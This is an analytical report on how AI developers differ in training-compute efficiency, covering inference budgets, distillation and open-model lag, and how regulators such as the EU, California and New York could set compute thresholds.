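These estimates are hard to reconcile. If a tenfold increase in inference compute helps as much as a 100-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute, and also about as much as tripling pre-training compute, then the 100-fold increase in reinforcement learning helps only about as much as tripling pre-training. Yet Epoch AI says that tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. The first increases in post-training compute may have been unusually productive, and the estimates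 use different models and tests. Until someone resolves the conflict, analysts should compare models at the same inference budget rather than convert between training and inference compute.

### How the inference budget changes a ranking

DeepSeek-V3.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking both took an estimated 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. On GPQA Diamond, DeepSeek reports 82.4 percent for V3.2, with an average of 7,000 tokens per answer, and 84.5 percent for Kimi, with 12,000. DeepSeek also trained a variant, V3.2-Speciale, with a weaker penalty for long answers, and reports that it scored 85.7 percent with 16,000 tokens.

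Suppose each model has to answer 1,000 such questions with a fixed total number of tokens. With 7 million tokens, V3.2 can answer all of them and gets 824 right. Kimi runs out after 583 questions and gets 84.5 percent of those right, or 493. The same calculation for other budgets gives:

| Total tokens | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Kimi K2 Thinking | V3.2-Speciale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 824 | 493 | 375 |
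| 12 million | 824 | 845 | 643 |
| 16 million | 824 | 845 | 857 |

DeepSeek's standard model does best at the lowest budget, Kimi at the middle one and DeepSeek's variant at the highest. The calculation exaggerates the differences at low budgets, because a user could ask Kimi for shorter answers instead of letting it run out of tokens. The differences between the full scores are also small enough that they could be due to chance.

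In this case, answer length may explain the whole difference between the two companies. If DeepSeek's score rises linearly with the logarithm of answer length from V3.2 to V3.2-Speciale, it reaches 84.5 percent at 12,000 tokens, matching Kimi's.

### Correcting for reasoning

Researchers disagree about whether gains from reasoning should count as efficiency. In the discussion of MIRI's catch-up estimate, Scher compared reasoning training to the adoption of the transformer, which researchers generally count as algorithmic progress. He accepted that inference compute might be different, since a developer may be using it in place of training compute. This distinction is sensible, because a training method that gets more capability from the same compute is more efficient, whereas a model that writes ten times as many tokens is using more compute after training.

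An analyst should therefore start by adding reinforcement learning to the operation count:

C ≈ 6 × N × D + 8 × N × T

N and D are active parameters and pre-training tokens, as before, and T is the number of tokens the model writes and learns from during reinforcement learning. Counting this training makes little difference so far, since adding 10 percent to V3.2's compute corresponds to only 0.4 ECI points. But if post-training grows tenfold from there, it will be as large as pre-training, and leaving it out will halve the compute counted.

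The inference budget matters more at present. It should be the same for both models and is best measured in FLOP, because a larger model uses more compute per token. The ECI can't be used for this step, because Claude Opus 4.6 scores 155.3 in Epoch AI's later table both without extended reasoning and with a budget of 120,000 tokens. The analyst needs individual benchmark scores reported with token counts.

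Reasoning models should also be compared only with each other. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model from February 2025, took an estimated 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and scored 142.0. Comparing it with the original DeepSeek-V3 gives DeepSeek a multiplier of 1.0, or no advantage. Comparing it with R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, raises the multiplier to 5.4, so matching the types of model widens the gap between developers in this case. Claude's compute is uncertain, but both calculations use the same figure, so the fivefold difference between them doesn't depend on it.

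Even among reasoning models, the result depends on the benchmark. Epoch AI found almost no gain from reasoning on about 10 percent of the benchmarks it examined. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's multiplier over its predecessor, measured with its largest reasoning budget, was four times as high on a mathematics competition as on GPQA Diamond. A developer that specialises in reasoning will therefore look most efficient on tests whose answers are easy to check.

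Reasoning also makes it harder to correct for release date. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI scores began rising 90 percent faster in about April 2024, and notes that this roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, although OpenAI didn't release o1-preview until September. Even so, a yearly rate of progress estimated from older models is probably too low for comparing an early reasoning model with a non-reasoning model released a year earlier.

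No study seems to have estimated the gap between developers with all of these corrections. The MIT regression excluded reasoning models. Among the eight models from late 2025 with similar training compute, leaving out the one that doesn't reason at length reduces the largest multiplier from about 7.5 to 5, but this depends on a single model. The large multipliers found earlier mostly came from comparing models of the same type, so matching models by type wouldn't shrink them. It is unknown whether the gap between Grok 4 and the Thinking version of Qwen3-235B would remain under a fixed inference budget.

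## Judging how far a developer with less compute can catch up

Many developers have far less compute than the companies they compete with. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*. The essay considers three ways a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute might keep up: inventing better methods, copying the leader's methods, or training on the outputs of the leader's models.

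Any of these narrows the gap only if it helps the smaller developer more than the larger one. If a method makes both three times as efficient, a tenfold lead stays tenfold.

A lead in compute can also be expressed as a lead in time. At the Llama 3.1 slope, ten times the compute adds 9 ECI points. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. A developer with the leader's methods and a tenth of its compute would then be about eight months behind, or 4 to 13 months behind if ten times the compute adds between 5 and 15 points.

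### Inventing better methods

A developer short of compute has a strong reason to look for savings. DeepSeek's compressed attention and the reinforcement learning method behind R1 are two results. A large developer may prefer familiar methods, because a risky idea that fails in a huge training run wastes much more money.

Testing whether an idea works at scale takes compute, and the larger developer can run more and bigger tests. It can also hire more easily. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for purchasing power. OpenAI and Google developed scaling laws, reasoning models and modern language models based on the transformer. Those ideas may not have needed much compute to think of, but companies with a lot of compute developed them first. Epoch AI concludes that if invention favours either developer,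 it is probably the larger one.

The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. According to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot reports that K3's methods are about 2.5 times as efficient as those of K2, its model from a year earlier. Epoch AI's 2024 study found that pre-training efficiency improves about threefold a year for developers in general. If Moonshot's larger rivals kept to that trend, Moonshot gained no ground on them.

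Some of K3's improvements build on DeepSeek's work. K3 calculates each expert's bias directly from the distribution of routing scores, instead of changing it in fixed-size steps as DeepSeek-V3 does, so it adjusts faster when the load changes. Moonshot has published the technique, so OpenAI and Google can use it too.

### Copying the leader's methods

A developer that copies a rival's methods doesn't have to repeat the rival's failed experiments. Methods spread when researchers change employers, talk to one another, or work out what a rival did from public hints. Just knowing that something is possible also helps, because a company will invest more in a goal that someone has already reached.

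Reasoning models spread quickly in this way. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 about four months later. Epoch AI repeats an unconfirmed account that Anthropic reproduced the technique within about two weeks of o1's announcement.

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins. Within seven months, a small academic team built a competitor, RoseTTAFold, knowing little more than the outline of AlphaFold 2's design. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold took about half as much compute, but it was less accurate, scoring 80.3 on a standard measure compared with AlphaFold 2's 90.2.

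Even a perfect copy takes time to train. During a three-month training run, the frontier moves 3.5 ECI points, which is equivalent to about 2.4 times the compute at the Llama 3.1 slope. The follower also has to find out which details matter, and the leader has good reason to keep them secret. The heavy spending on experiments at MiniMax and Z.ai suggests that they still have to do their own research despite copying.

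Larger developers can also copy smaller ones. This may be easier than the reverse, because developers of open models often publish their methods in detail, while the leading closed developers publish much less. Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold difference in compute.

### How distillation works

A model that has already cost a great deal to train can teach another one cheaply. In the original form of distillation, the student model learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token. Training reduces the quantity

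Σ p_T · ln(p_T / p_S)

where p_T is the teacher's probability for a token, p_S is the student's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The result is zero when the two models agree. If the teacher gives one word a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, the student learns that both are reasonable, whereas a single piece of text written by the teacher would contain only one of them.

A company that uses a rival's closed model usually sees only the text the model produces. It can send the model many prompts, discard the bad answers, and fine-tune its own model to predict the good ones. People call this distillation too.

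DeepSeek distilled R1 into Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with about 800,000 examples averaging around 5,000 tokens, or some 4 billion tokens in all. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on that much text takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a tiny fraction of the 3.3 × 10²⁴ used to train DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI gives the scores:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
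| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student reached 95 percent of R1's score on MATH but only 69 percent on the science benchmark GPQA. Epoch AI estimates that distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed several-fold for GPQA and by several orders of magnitude for MATH. The MATH result overstates how well mathematical skill transfers, because most of these models score above 90 percent, which leaves little room for differences between them to show. On AIME, a harder mathematics test, the same student reached only 70 percent of R1's score.

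### How much compute distillation saves

The savings from distillation seem to be much smaller across many subjects than on the MATH benchmark. Epoch AI points to Olmo 3, which outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's training, so the sixfold saving is best read as an upper limit on what distillation contributed.

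Apertus is a family of open multilingual models. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) reports that the family's distilled models, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, were competitive with others of similar size while taking 2 to 10 times less compute to train. These models are far smaller than frontier models. The saving also depends on someone else having already trained the teacher model, the original Apertus 8B, whose pre-training took about 18 times as much compute as training the largest distilled model.

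Learning from a teacher's long reasoning doesn't always help. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) used one teacher to write both ordinary answers and long reasoning for the same prompts, then trained students on each. With training and inference compute held equal, a larger student trained on ordinary answers usually matched or beat a smaller one trained on long reasoning. Learning from long reasoning became competitive only for students with at least 7 billion parameters, and mainly on open-ended tasks.

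Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes a tenfold gap several times smaller but doesn't close it. That seems reasonable, though the evidence is thin and mixes savings in tokens, parameters and FLOP. Distillation is also limited because a distilled model may do better on benchmarks than in general use, and the leader can keep its best model private. Learning to act in varied environments also seems to require large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts.

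Of the three routes, distillation most clearly favours the follower, because the leader has no stronger rival to learn from. The leader can still distil its own models, but smaller developers do this too, so it gives neither side an advantage. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), for example, describes combining specialist models by distillation, as DeepSeek had done for V3.2, and Moonshot did much the same for K3 with nine teachers of its own.

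### Anthropic's allegations

Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's abilities through more than 16 million exchanges. It says it identified the companies with high confidence from IP addresses, request data and, in some cases, information from industry partners. It also says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

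Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar claim about DeepSeek to a US House committee, saying that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs.

Anthropic competes with the three companies and supports limits on chip sales to China, so it has an interest in attributing their progress to its own models. Its statement describes the evidence but doesn't include the account records, so outsiders can't check the attribution. Anthropic accepts that distillation is a legitimate and common technique, but objects to competitors breaking its terms of service and regional restrictions to do it.

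The alleged volumes differ enormously. The researcher Nathan Lambert suggests that an exchange contains about 10,000 tokens, which gives these rough totals:

| Developer | Alleged exchanges | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.5 billion |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | 34 billion |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 130 billion |

MiniMax's total is more than 30 times what DeepSeek needed to distil R1 into the Qwen models. Lambert thinks this much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. DeepSeek's total is less than half of what it used for Qwen, so it probably doesn't explain much of the company's general efficiency. It may still have been valuable for particular purposes, since Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning.

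Anthropic says the three companies' progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but does not estimate how much compute they saved.

### How far behind open models are

Developers of open models usually have less compute than the leading closed developers, so the gap between open and closed models is a rough measure of how well they have kept up. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026, the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The average difference in score was 8 points, with a 90 percent interval of 7 to 11.

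The four-month figure is a low estimate of the lag, because an open model counts as having caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5 percent of the simulations used to measure uncertainty. If the open model must have the higher score, the lag rises to six months. Training aimed at public benchmarks may also inflate open models' scores, and closed developers don't release all of their best models, so the true gap may be larger still.

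DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model from April 2026, shows how much the measured gap depends on the choice of tests. DeepSeek put it 3 to 6 months behind the frontier. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put it about 8 months behind, at the level of GPT-5. In mathematics it scored 96 to 97 percent, close to GPT-5.5's 96 to 100 percent. But it scored 44 percent on a private software test, compared with GPT-5.5's 78 percent, and 32 percent on a set of hacking challenges, compared with 71 percent. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, so its figure is probably the better guide to overall ability.

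Kimi K3's release led to even wider disagreement. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding on Arena, a site that ranks models. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* put the gap at 3 to 5 months, while *On Kimi K3 Its Capabilities and Related Discontents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, put it at about six. UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American testing institutes, found in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that K3 was significantly weaker at hacking tasks than the most recent frontier models. On this evidence, K3 had reached the frontier in some skills but not overall.

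### Why a lag doesn't give a multiplier

A lag measured in months depends on how fast the frontier moves. The 8-point gap takes about seven months to cross at 14 ECI points a year, but would take sixteen months at 6 points a year, Epoch AI's rate for non-reasoning models. If the frontier slowed, open developers could therefore appear to fall further behind without becoming any less efficient.

Using the 8-point gap itself avoids this problem, but an analyst still needs to know how much compute each side used. At the Llama 3.1 slope, 8 points correspond to a factor of 10^(8/9), or about 7.7, in effective compute. The open developers' multiplier over the closed ones is then R/7.7, where R is the unknown ratio of training compute:

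| Closed models' compute relative to open models' | Multiplier at slope 5 | Slope 9 | Slope 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 0.08 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 10 times | 0.25 | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| 30 times | 0.75 | 3.9 | 8.8 |
| 100 times | 2.5 | 13 | 29 |

The same gap in scores could mean that open developers are much less efficient than closed ones or much more efficient, depending on R, and estimates of R are guesswork. A commenter on the LessWrong post guessed from Anthropic's prices that Claude Opus 4.8 has 650 billion active parameters, about six times as many as K3. If both models had trained on the same number of tokens, Opus would have taken six times as much compute as K3. If Opus had also trained on proportionally more tokens, it would have taken 39 times as much.

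Comparing an open model with GPT-5 at least provides an estimate for both sides. *DeepSeek-V4* gives V4-Pro 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens:

6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This estimate of V4-Pro's training compute matches Epoch AI's and is about a seventh of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. If the two models are equally capable, as CAISI found, V4-Pro's raw multiplier is 6.8. V4-Pro came out eight and a half months after GPT-5, so if progress is sixfold a year, its corrected multiplier is 1.9. The same calculation gives a corrected multiplier of about 3 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which scores 148.2 on the ECI, compared with 150.0 for GPT-5. But Epoch AI's compute estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, so neither result is enough to conclude that the Chinese developers were more efficient.

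According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, K3 has about 104 billion active parameters, twice as many as V4-Pro. If Moonshot trained K3 on as many tokens as V4-Pro, the training took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 3.6 times as much as K2.5. The extra compute alone would add 5 ECI points. A preliminary, unofficial score puts K3 about 7.5 points above K2.5, so most of the gain may have come from using more compute.

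### Can efficiency offset a tenfold gap?

Some developers have already overcome compute gaps much larger than tenfold. In 2025, DeepSeek's March update of V3 matched GPT-4.5 and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B nearly matched Grok 4, each with about a hundredth of its rival's estimated compute. After Moonshot released K3, Anika Somaia, who works at Google DeepMind, argued that US export controls and the industry's enormous spending on data centres both assume that compute determines capability. The Decoder reported her argument, along with the fact that Moonshot has only about 300 employees.

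However, matching one large developer is easier than matching the best of them. When DeepSeek caught up with GPT-4.5, OpenAI's o1 had been out for three months and scored more than 5 points higher than either. Qwen3 came closer to the frontier, 1.5 points below OpenAI's o3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 less than two weeks later. A smaller developer can overtake a rival that uses its compute badly, but to lead the field it has to be far more efficient than every large developer.

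SemiAnalysis took the opposite view to Somaia's a few days before K3 came out, calling Chinese developers "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". The record so far supports SemiAnalysis's view. Epoch AI found that American companies had developed every model at the frontier since 2023, and that Chinese models were an average of seven months behind. If both sides had equally good methods, a tenfold disadvantage in compute would produce a similar lag of eight months. If distillation made the smaller developer three to five times as efficient as the larger one, the same disadvantage would produce a lag of only two to four months.

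The match with the seven-month average could be a coincidence, because nobody outside the companies knows the actual ratio of compute. Still, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute can probably reach the leader's present level within about a year, though it seems unlikely to take the lead unless it makes a breakthrough that others can't quickly copy.

Moonshot doesn't seem to be counting on efficiency alone. According to genaiassembling, Moonshot argues in its K3 report that developers of open models have concentrated on post-training and inference while their base models have stayed about the same size. Moonshot expects the gap to the strongest closed models to keep widening unless these developers also scale up pre-training.

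## Setting a compute limit when developers differ in efficiency

If a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute can reach the leader's present level within about a year, a rule that covers only the largest training runs will soon miss models as capable as the leader's are today. Suppose a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP gives real help to someone building a biological weapon. Other developers are planning runs of various sizes. Nobody can test their models before they exist, so the regulator has to decide how large a run must be before it presumes that the model will have the same ability.

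### Adding a margin for efficiency

One way to set the limit is to start from the compute of the model that caused the concern and divide it by two allowances:

limit = C / (s × g^t)

C is that model's training compute. The developer spread, s, is how many times more efficient a rival might be than the model's developer. As before, g is the yearly rate of algorithmic progress, and t is how many years the limit has to hold before the regulator revises it. A rival that is s times as efficient needs only C/s to match the model today, and better methods reduce that by a further factor of g each year.

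If the spread is 4 and progress is 3-fold a year, a limit that has to hold for one year is 10²⁶ / 12, or about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the spread is 10 and progress is 6-fold a year, the limit is 10²⁶ / 60, or about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Both pairs of values are within the range of the earlier estimates, but the limits differ fivefold.

The limit also depends on how often the regulator can revise it:

| Time the limit must hold | s = 4, g = 3 | s = 10, g = 6 |
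|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 1 year | 8.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ |

Under the faster assumptions, a regulator that can act every three months can set its limit 23 times higher than one that can act only every two years. To get the same protection, the slower regulator needs a lower limit, which covers many more harmless models.

A catch-up rate can replace both allowances. MIRI's Aaron Scher expected a 20-fold yearly fall, which gives a limit of 5 × 10²⁴, but his 80 percent interval gives limits from 5 × 10²³ to 5 × 10²⁵. Catch-up rates already include part of the spread, so a regulator who set g to 20 and also divided by s would count some of the same advantage twice.

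### How the margin would have worked in 2025

A margin lowers the compute limit, which puts more harmless training runs over it. For example, suppose a regulator had decided in August 2025 that GPT-5's general level of capability, 150.0 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), was a concern. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 was trained with 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the one-year limit would be 5.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the smaller margin and 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the larger one.

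Over the next year, Chinese developers released at least eight open models with usable compute estimates. The higher limit would have caught three of them: DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3, which reached about GPT-5's level or above, and Kimi K2.5, which fell less than two points short. The lower limit would have caught all eight, but the other five fell between 3.5 and 8.6 points short. The lower limit would therefore have wrongly caught six models instead of one, without catching any more that were capable enough.

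The real number of false alarms would have been higher, because Epoch AI concentrates on models near the frontier. Many companies can afford a run of 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which costs less than $1 million at the H100 rental price that Heim and Koessler assumed.

The same margins would have failed badly with GPT-4.5, which scored 137.7 and took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. They give limits of 3.2 × 10²⁵ and 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Within a year of GPT-4.5's release, at least ten models had scored higher with less than 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so even the lower limit would have missed all of them. The first version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scored higher than GPT-4.5 only two months after its release, with about a 79th of the compute. Most of these models reason at length and GPT-4.5 doesn't, but a regulator worried about what models can do would still want the limit to cover them.

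The margins failed because GPT-4.5 was an inefficient way to reach that score, and other developers needed much less compute. If a developer that needs 10²⁶ FLOP is ten times less efficient than a typical one, a typical rival needs 10²⁵ FLOP, and a rival four times more efficient than typical needs 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. In that case, s should be 40 instead of 4.

A regulator can avoid much of this error by basing C on the model that reached the capability with the least compute. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5, DeepSeek-R1 had already scored 139.9 with about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. R1 was efficient, so few rivals were likely to be much more efficient at the time, and s could be close to 1. Allowing only for a year of 3-fold progress gives a limit of 1.2 × 10²⁴, which would have caught all ten models. Keeping s at 4 would have lowered the limit to 2.9 × 10²³ for little benefit.

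### The chance that a smaller run is as capable

The margin rule gives a single cut-off, but a rival just below it is almost as likely to be dangerous as one just above. A regulator may therefore prefer to estimate the probability that a smaller run matches the first model's capability.

Suppose the base-10 logarithm of efficiency follows a bell curve across developers, with standard deviation σ. At σ = 0.3, a typical developer is about 2 times more or less efficient than average, and at σ = 0.6 about 4 times. If two developers' efficiencies are independent, the variances add, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of √2 × σ. A rival with 1/k of the first developer's compute matches it only by being at least k times as efficient:

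P = 1 − Φ( log₁₀(k) / (√2 × σ) )

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. For a rival with a tenth of the compute, log₁₀(k) is 1. At σ = 0.3, the rival has to be 1 / 0.42, or 2.4, standard deviations better than the first developer, and the probability of that is about 1 percent. At σ = 0.6, it has to be 1.2 standard deviations better, and the probability is 12 percent.

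| Rival's position | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the compute | 8% | 24% |
| A tenth of the compute | 1% | 12% |
| A sixtieth of the compute | under 0.01% | 2% |
| A tenth of the compute, one year later (g = 3) | 11% | 27% |
| At least one of ten rivals, each with a tenth | 6% | 45% |

Ten rivals pose less than ten times the risk of one, because they are all compared with the same first model. If that model was trained efficiently, probably none of the ten will match it.

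The answer depends heavily on the first developer's efficiency. At σ = 0.6, a random rival with a tenth of the compute has a 5 percent chance of matching a first developer of average efficiency. The chance rises to 25 percent if the first developer was one standard deviation less efficient than average, and falls to 0.4 percent if it was one standard deviation more efficient.

The higher value of σ fits the data better. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* reports a 41-fold spread among one developer's models, which corresponds to a σ of 0.63. The averages of the study's ten named developers have a standard deviation of about 0.46. Combining the two gives a σ of 0.78 for a random model from a random developer, and an 18 percent chance that such a model matches a rival with ten times its compute. Errors in the compute figures inflate these estimates, so 12 percent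 is a reasonable working estimate. For competition mathematics, where the gap among one developer's models was 186-fold, the chance would be at least 21 percent.

The calculation rests on some doubtful assumptions. Developers hire one another's staff and read the same papers, so their efficiencies are probably correlated, and a correlation of 0.5 would lower the result from 12 percent to 5 percent. Distillation from the first model would raise the result. The bell curve may also be wrong in its tails, which matters most for the smallest probabilities. The formula assumes that an efficiency advantage is the same at 10²⁵ FLOP as at 10²⁶, and that users give both models the same inference budget.

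The probability at which a regulator should act depends on what happens to a developer above the limit. If missing a dangerous model does 100 times as much harm as reviewing a harmless one, a review is worthwhile whenever the chance of a match is above 1 percent. At σ = 0.6, this puts the limit at about 1/94 of the first model's compute, before allowing for progress. Banning a harmless model does much more harm than reviewing it. If missing a dangerous model does only 8 times as much harm as banning a harmless one, the limit would rise to about 1/10 of the first model's compute.

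### Compute thresholds in current law

Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and poses systemic risk. As Heim and Koessler explain, the model's provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. These duties have applied since August 2025. Enforcement began a year later, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The 2026 amendments postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems but did not suspend the duties on general-purpose models, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes.

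California and New York both set their compute threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. California counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, according to the copy of its law in the AGORA database of AI legislation, *California SB 53* (2025). A company that trains a model above the threshold is a "frontier developer" and must publish basic information about the model and report critical safety incidents. If the company and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) has the same compute and revenue figures. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

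| | Compute threshold | Other test | How the threshold can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 10²⁵ FLOP | The Commission can designate a model by its capabilities | The Commission can amend it by delegated act |
| California | 10²⁶ FLOP | $500 million revenue for the heavier duties | A state department recommends changes yearly from 2027; the legislature decides |
| New York | 10²⁶ FLOP | $500 million revenue for the heavier duties | A state office can recommend changes yearly from 2028; the legislature decides |

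The EU has the most flexible system. The Commission can classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It can also change the threshold, and Article 51 of the EU AI Act lists "algorithmic improvements" as one reason to do so. Recital 111 adds that thresholds should be strong predictors of a model's capabilities and risk.

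California's Department of Technology can only advise. It must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute does well on all three, which is a reason to keep it even if it becomes a poorer guide to capability. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have let a new state agency set the compute limit from 2027, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. In SB 53, legislators acknowledged that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may become dangerous, and left that problem to future legislation.

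If a capability is first reached with 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP leaves a tenfold margin for developers who can reach it with less. If the most efficient developer needs a quarter as much compute, and the compute required falls 3-fold each year, that margin lasts ten months. If that developer needs only a tenth as much, the margin is gone from the start. California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶ FLOP, which leaves no margin in either case.

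Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP and GPT-5 with 6.6 × 10²⁵. GPT-4.5 would therefore be a frontier model under California's definition and GPT-5 would not, although GPT-5 scores 12 points higher on the ECI. OpenAI would still be a frontier developer because of GPT-4.5, but Moonshot would not be, since Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K3 is about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The GPT-5 estimate is speculative, so GPT-5 may be above the threshold.

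DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The EU also counts the compute used for fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. If DeepSeek used even 5 percent as much compute for those as for pre-training, the total is above the threshold. DeepSeek-V3.2's post-training took more than 10 percent as much compute as its pre-training, so V4-Pro is probably covered. A small change in what the regulator counts can therefore determine whether the law covers a model as capable as GPT-5.

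An earlier version of New York's bill, published by the State Senate, included any model distilled from a frontier model, whatever its own FLOP count. The definition in the amended law has no such clause, so it would exclude a distilled model with far fewer than 10²⁶ FLOP.

### Whether the threshold should go up or down

European governments have mostly argued for a higher threshold. Luca Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex, in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, that France and Germany wanted to raise it to reduce the burden on their own companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and other experts supported revising the threshold and giving developers a way to rebut the presumption. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a lobbying submission in the Bundestag lobby register, asked for 10²⁶ FLOP on the grounds that 10²⁵ would cover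 less capable models than the Act was originally meant to cover. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months.

DeepSeek's results suggest correcting the threshold in the opposite direction. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes a speaker who said that many models were probably above the threshold already, while DeepSeek had shown that developers could reach frontier capabilities with less compute. He thought the EU should adjust the threshold and add direct indicators of capability.

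Whether the threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. If the aim is to supervise the most advanced models, the threshold should rise as the largest training runs grow, or it will cover more and more ordinary models. It should fall as methods improve if the aim is to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability. The EU and California mostly pursue the first aim, since Article 51 refers to the "state of the art" and California's department must keep its definition focused on models "at the frontier". A regulator worried about biological weapons has the second aim, which a threshold that rises with the frontier will serve badly.

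Heim and Koessler list better algorithms as a reason to lower the threshold. They list evidence that the models it covers are fairly harmless as a reason to raise it, along with the growing number of small companies that can afford training runs above it. They add that the right level depends on how many people would misuse a model and how well society can defend itself.

### The case for compute as a first filter

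Heim and Koessler think that regulators should use compute only to decide which models to examine. A developer above the threshold would notify the regulator and test its model, and the results would determine which safety measures it needs. If the regulator requires precautions before the tests are finished, it should be able to lift them later. On this view, a false alarm means some paperwork and testing for the developer, so the threshold can be low enough to allow for differences in efficiency.

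The computer scientist Sara Hooker opposes fixed compute thresholds. In a 2024 paper, she called them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which quotes her paper, adds that extra inference compute can make a model more capable without counting toward a training threshold, and that distillation can keep a capable model below the limit.

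Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker neglects the limited purpose of thresholds and misdescribes the laws that use them. They are right that her objection is much weaker against a threshold used as a filter than against one that decides which safety measures a model needs. But a filter still fails if it lets a dangerous model through, and one based on GPT-4.5's compute would have let through the ten models that beat GPT-4.5 with about a hundredth of that compute. Hooker's criticism is therefore a good argument against a threshold that a legislature sets once and rarely revisits, but it doesn't show that regulators should ignore compute.

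Heim and Koessler's 2024 advice that regulators count only pre-training compute has also become less convincing. They gave it partly because fine-tuning used around 1 percent as much compute, and 14 percent in the largest case they knew of, though they acknowledged that improvements after pre-training could be worth 5 to 20 times as much training compute. Reinforcement learning now takes a growing share of compute, so California's broader count is the better choice. But it still measures only the operations, not the capability gained from them. If post-training adds 10 percent to a model's FLOP count but is worth a fivefold increase in pre-training, the model will look only slightly bigger, so the regulator has to allow for the rest of the gain in s or g.

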